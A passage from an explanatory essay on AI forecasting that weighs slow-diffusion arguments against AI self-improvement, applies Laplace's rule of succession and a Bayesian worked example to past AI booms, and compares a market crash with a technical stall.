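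Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about AI is less convincing. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, so a change to the product removed the obstacle almost at once. They also noted that ChatGPT had taken a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, but it has since grown much faster. They would reply that having many users is not the same as diffusion, because most people may use AI briefly and for minor tasks. In 2024, for example, only about 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

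People who expect rapid change think AI will remove many of these obstacles itself. As Williams (2026) describes their position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, which will speed up progress and quickly produce systems far more capable than any person. They expect those systems to then transform the world much faster than electricity did.

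There is some evidence for the first step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found that AI was already speeding up AI research by more than he had expected, and that this effect was growing. He was less sure that progress would keep accelerating. Better AI helps researchers produce still better AI, but each round of improvement may also be harder than the last. Ray Solomonoff modelled a similar loop in 1985 without any data on its strength. Forecasters now have some data but disagree about what it means. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's recent acceleration may be a single jump from training models to reason, which OpenAI had made a year earlier. If so, AI's help with its own development need not be the cause.

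Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that a break such as AI improving itself could make the slow-adoption framework wrong. He doubts that any laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work, because people would still do the parts of a job that nobody can specify as a task. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not prove that AI belongs with earlier technologies. This objection is correct, since a technology that later improved itself could also start slowly.

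The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree mainly about speed. Narayanan told his audience that he was not an AI sceptic and that AI was a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is a forecast of transformative AI by the definition used here. The history of expert systems offers little evidence about speed, because those systems never became capable enough for slow adoption to be the main obstacle.

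### Counting past failures

Some people try to turn the history of AI into a probability. One simple method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, the rule estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose each AI boom counts as one attempt at human-level AI. The booms of the 1960s and 1980s both failed, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the present boom's chance of success at (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25 percent.

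If each year counts as an attempt, the 70 years since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 are 70 failures, and the chance of success next year is (0 + 1) / (70 + 2), or about 1.4 percent.

A boom lasts longer than a year, which explains part of the difference. But even over the next ten years, counting failed years gives only about 12 percent, half the figure from counting booms. Both calculations use the same facts, so the remaining difference comes from the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison.

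A third choice, counting goals that machines once seemed unable to reach, gives a very different answer. Machines can now win at chess, read handwriting, recognise speech, translate and drive, all to a useful standard. With all five goals reached, the rule gives the next one a 6/7 chance, or 86 percent. This list is biased because it leaves out everything machines still cannot do, but someone who counts only failed booms has also chosen cases that all ended the same way.

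The rule is also crude because it treats every attempt as having the same unknown chance of success, as if a researcher with a Lisp machine in 1986 were as likely to succeed as a company with a modern data centre. It ignores everything except the final result. In 1956, with no failures yet to count, it would have implied an even chance of human-level AI arriving within a year.

### How much is excitement worth as evidence?

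Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, allows a better test of the argument from the 1980s. It requires estimating how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI is near, which means odds of 1 to 9. The reader then notices great excitement among AI researchers and investors. If such excitement appears 90 percent of the time when transformative AI is near and 45 percent of the time when it is not, seeing it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 percent.

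The reader next learns that people became very excited in the 1980s, although success was far off. This suggests that false alarms are common, so the reader now puts the chance of such excitement when success is far off at 80 percent instead of 45 percent. Excitement is then only 90/80, or 1.125, times as likely when success is near as when it is far off. It therefore raises the probability that success is near from the original 10 percent to only 11 percent.

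History justifies this large discount, which removes almost all the extra belief that the excitement had created but does not bring the probability below the original 10 percent. The owner of a smoke alarm that often goes off for no reason should ignore it, but should not conclude that the house is safer when it rings. Excitement would be evidence against AI only if people got more excited when success was further away, and two failed booms are far too few to show that they do.

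Suppose an independent measurement of AI's abilities gives a result that is ten times as likely if success is near as if it is not. The odds after the discount were 1.125 to 9. Multiplying by ten makes them 11.25 to 9, a probability of 56 percent. Without the discount for the 1980s, the probability would have been 69 percent. The history still lowers the probability, but the measurement changes it much more.

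| Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% |
| Excitement, if it is twice as likely when success is near | 18% |
| Excitement, after the lesson of the 1980s | 11% |
| The discounted excitement and a measurement ten times likelier when success is near | 56% |

The final figure therefore depends heavily on whether a factor of ten is right for a real measurement. If the measurement were only three times as likely when success was near as when it was not, the figure would be 27 percent. The measurement must also be independent of the excitement. Researchers at OpenAI are excited partly because they have seen their own models' results, so counting both the results and the excitement at full strength would count some of the evidence twice.

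The 1980s are more useful for judging what a particular result is evidence for than as a general warning about hype. XCON did well enough in tests for DEC to start using it, and DARPA's vehicle met its early targets on familiar roads. Both results were real, but they would have been quite likely even if general machine intelligence was decades away. Someone who thinks a modern result is ten times likelier if transformative AI is near should be able to explain how it differs from those two. A proof of an open problem differs in one respect, because nobody could have fitted the program to the answer, but a high score on a familiar benchmark differs much less.

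### A market crash or a technical stall

Haigh thinks investors will lose money even if AI lives up to the hype, because investors in the most fashionable industries usually do. The fall in share prices that people often expect to begin the next AI winter could therefore happen even if the technology succeeds. Railways transformed the United States in the late 19th century, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan made a fortune by buying up the struggling companies cheaply. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its investors were right that the internet would be important, but they paid too much. Cisco has since dropped out of the top 50, though its sales and profits are now higher than they were then.

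Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology disappoints people and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In realism, expectations come down slowly and the technology becomes an ordinary component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but does not rule out explosion.

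These endings can overlap. The internet is Senator's example of an explosion and Haigh's example of a crash. Expert systems disillusioned investors but became a useful component in some company software. Senator also mentions a danger with no precedent in the 1980s. Companies racing each other could release AI that causes a disaster, leading to severe regulation and a loss of funding because AI was too dangerous rather than too weak.

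A crash today would probably affect research more than the one around 1990 did. Statistical speech recognition and neural networks advanced during the last AI winter partly because small groups could work on them with modest budgets. Today's leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, and investors provide much of the money. Losing that money could slow progress even if the methods still worked. But the data centres would remain after a crash, and new owners could buy them cheaply, as Morgan bought railways. The richest technology companies could also keep paying for research out of their profits.

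In a technical stall, by contrast, models would stop getting better at predicting text, and their scores on hard tests would level off for several years even though companies kept spending. That would be strong evidence against Hassabis's and Legg's dates, and it would probably cause a crash too, because many investors are paying for future abilities. If AI shares instead fell by half while models kept improving and began to pass Epoch AI's tests of real work, investors would have lost money even though the technology was progressing as its forecasters had predicted.
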